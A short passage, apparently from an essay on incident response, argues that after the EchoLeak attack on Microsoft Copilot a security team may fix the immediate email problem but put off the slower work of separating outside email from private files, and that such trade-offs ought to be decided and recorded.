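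A team that keeps two lists may still finish only one. Security staff can often block a sender and remove an email within a day, and the incident may then look resolved. Separating outside email from private files could take months and make Copilot less useful, so its managers have reasons to delay. They may reasonably decide that the feature is worth the risk, but someone should have to make that decision and record why. For EchoLeak, the entry about the closed report would probably be the hardest to settle, because changing how Microsoft assesses reports would affect many products besides Copilot.
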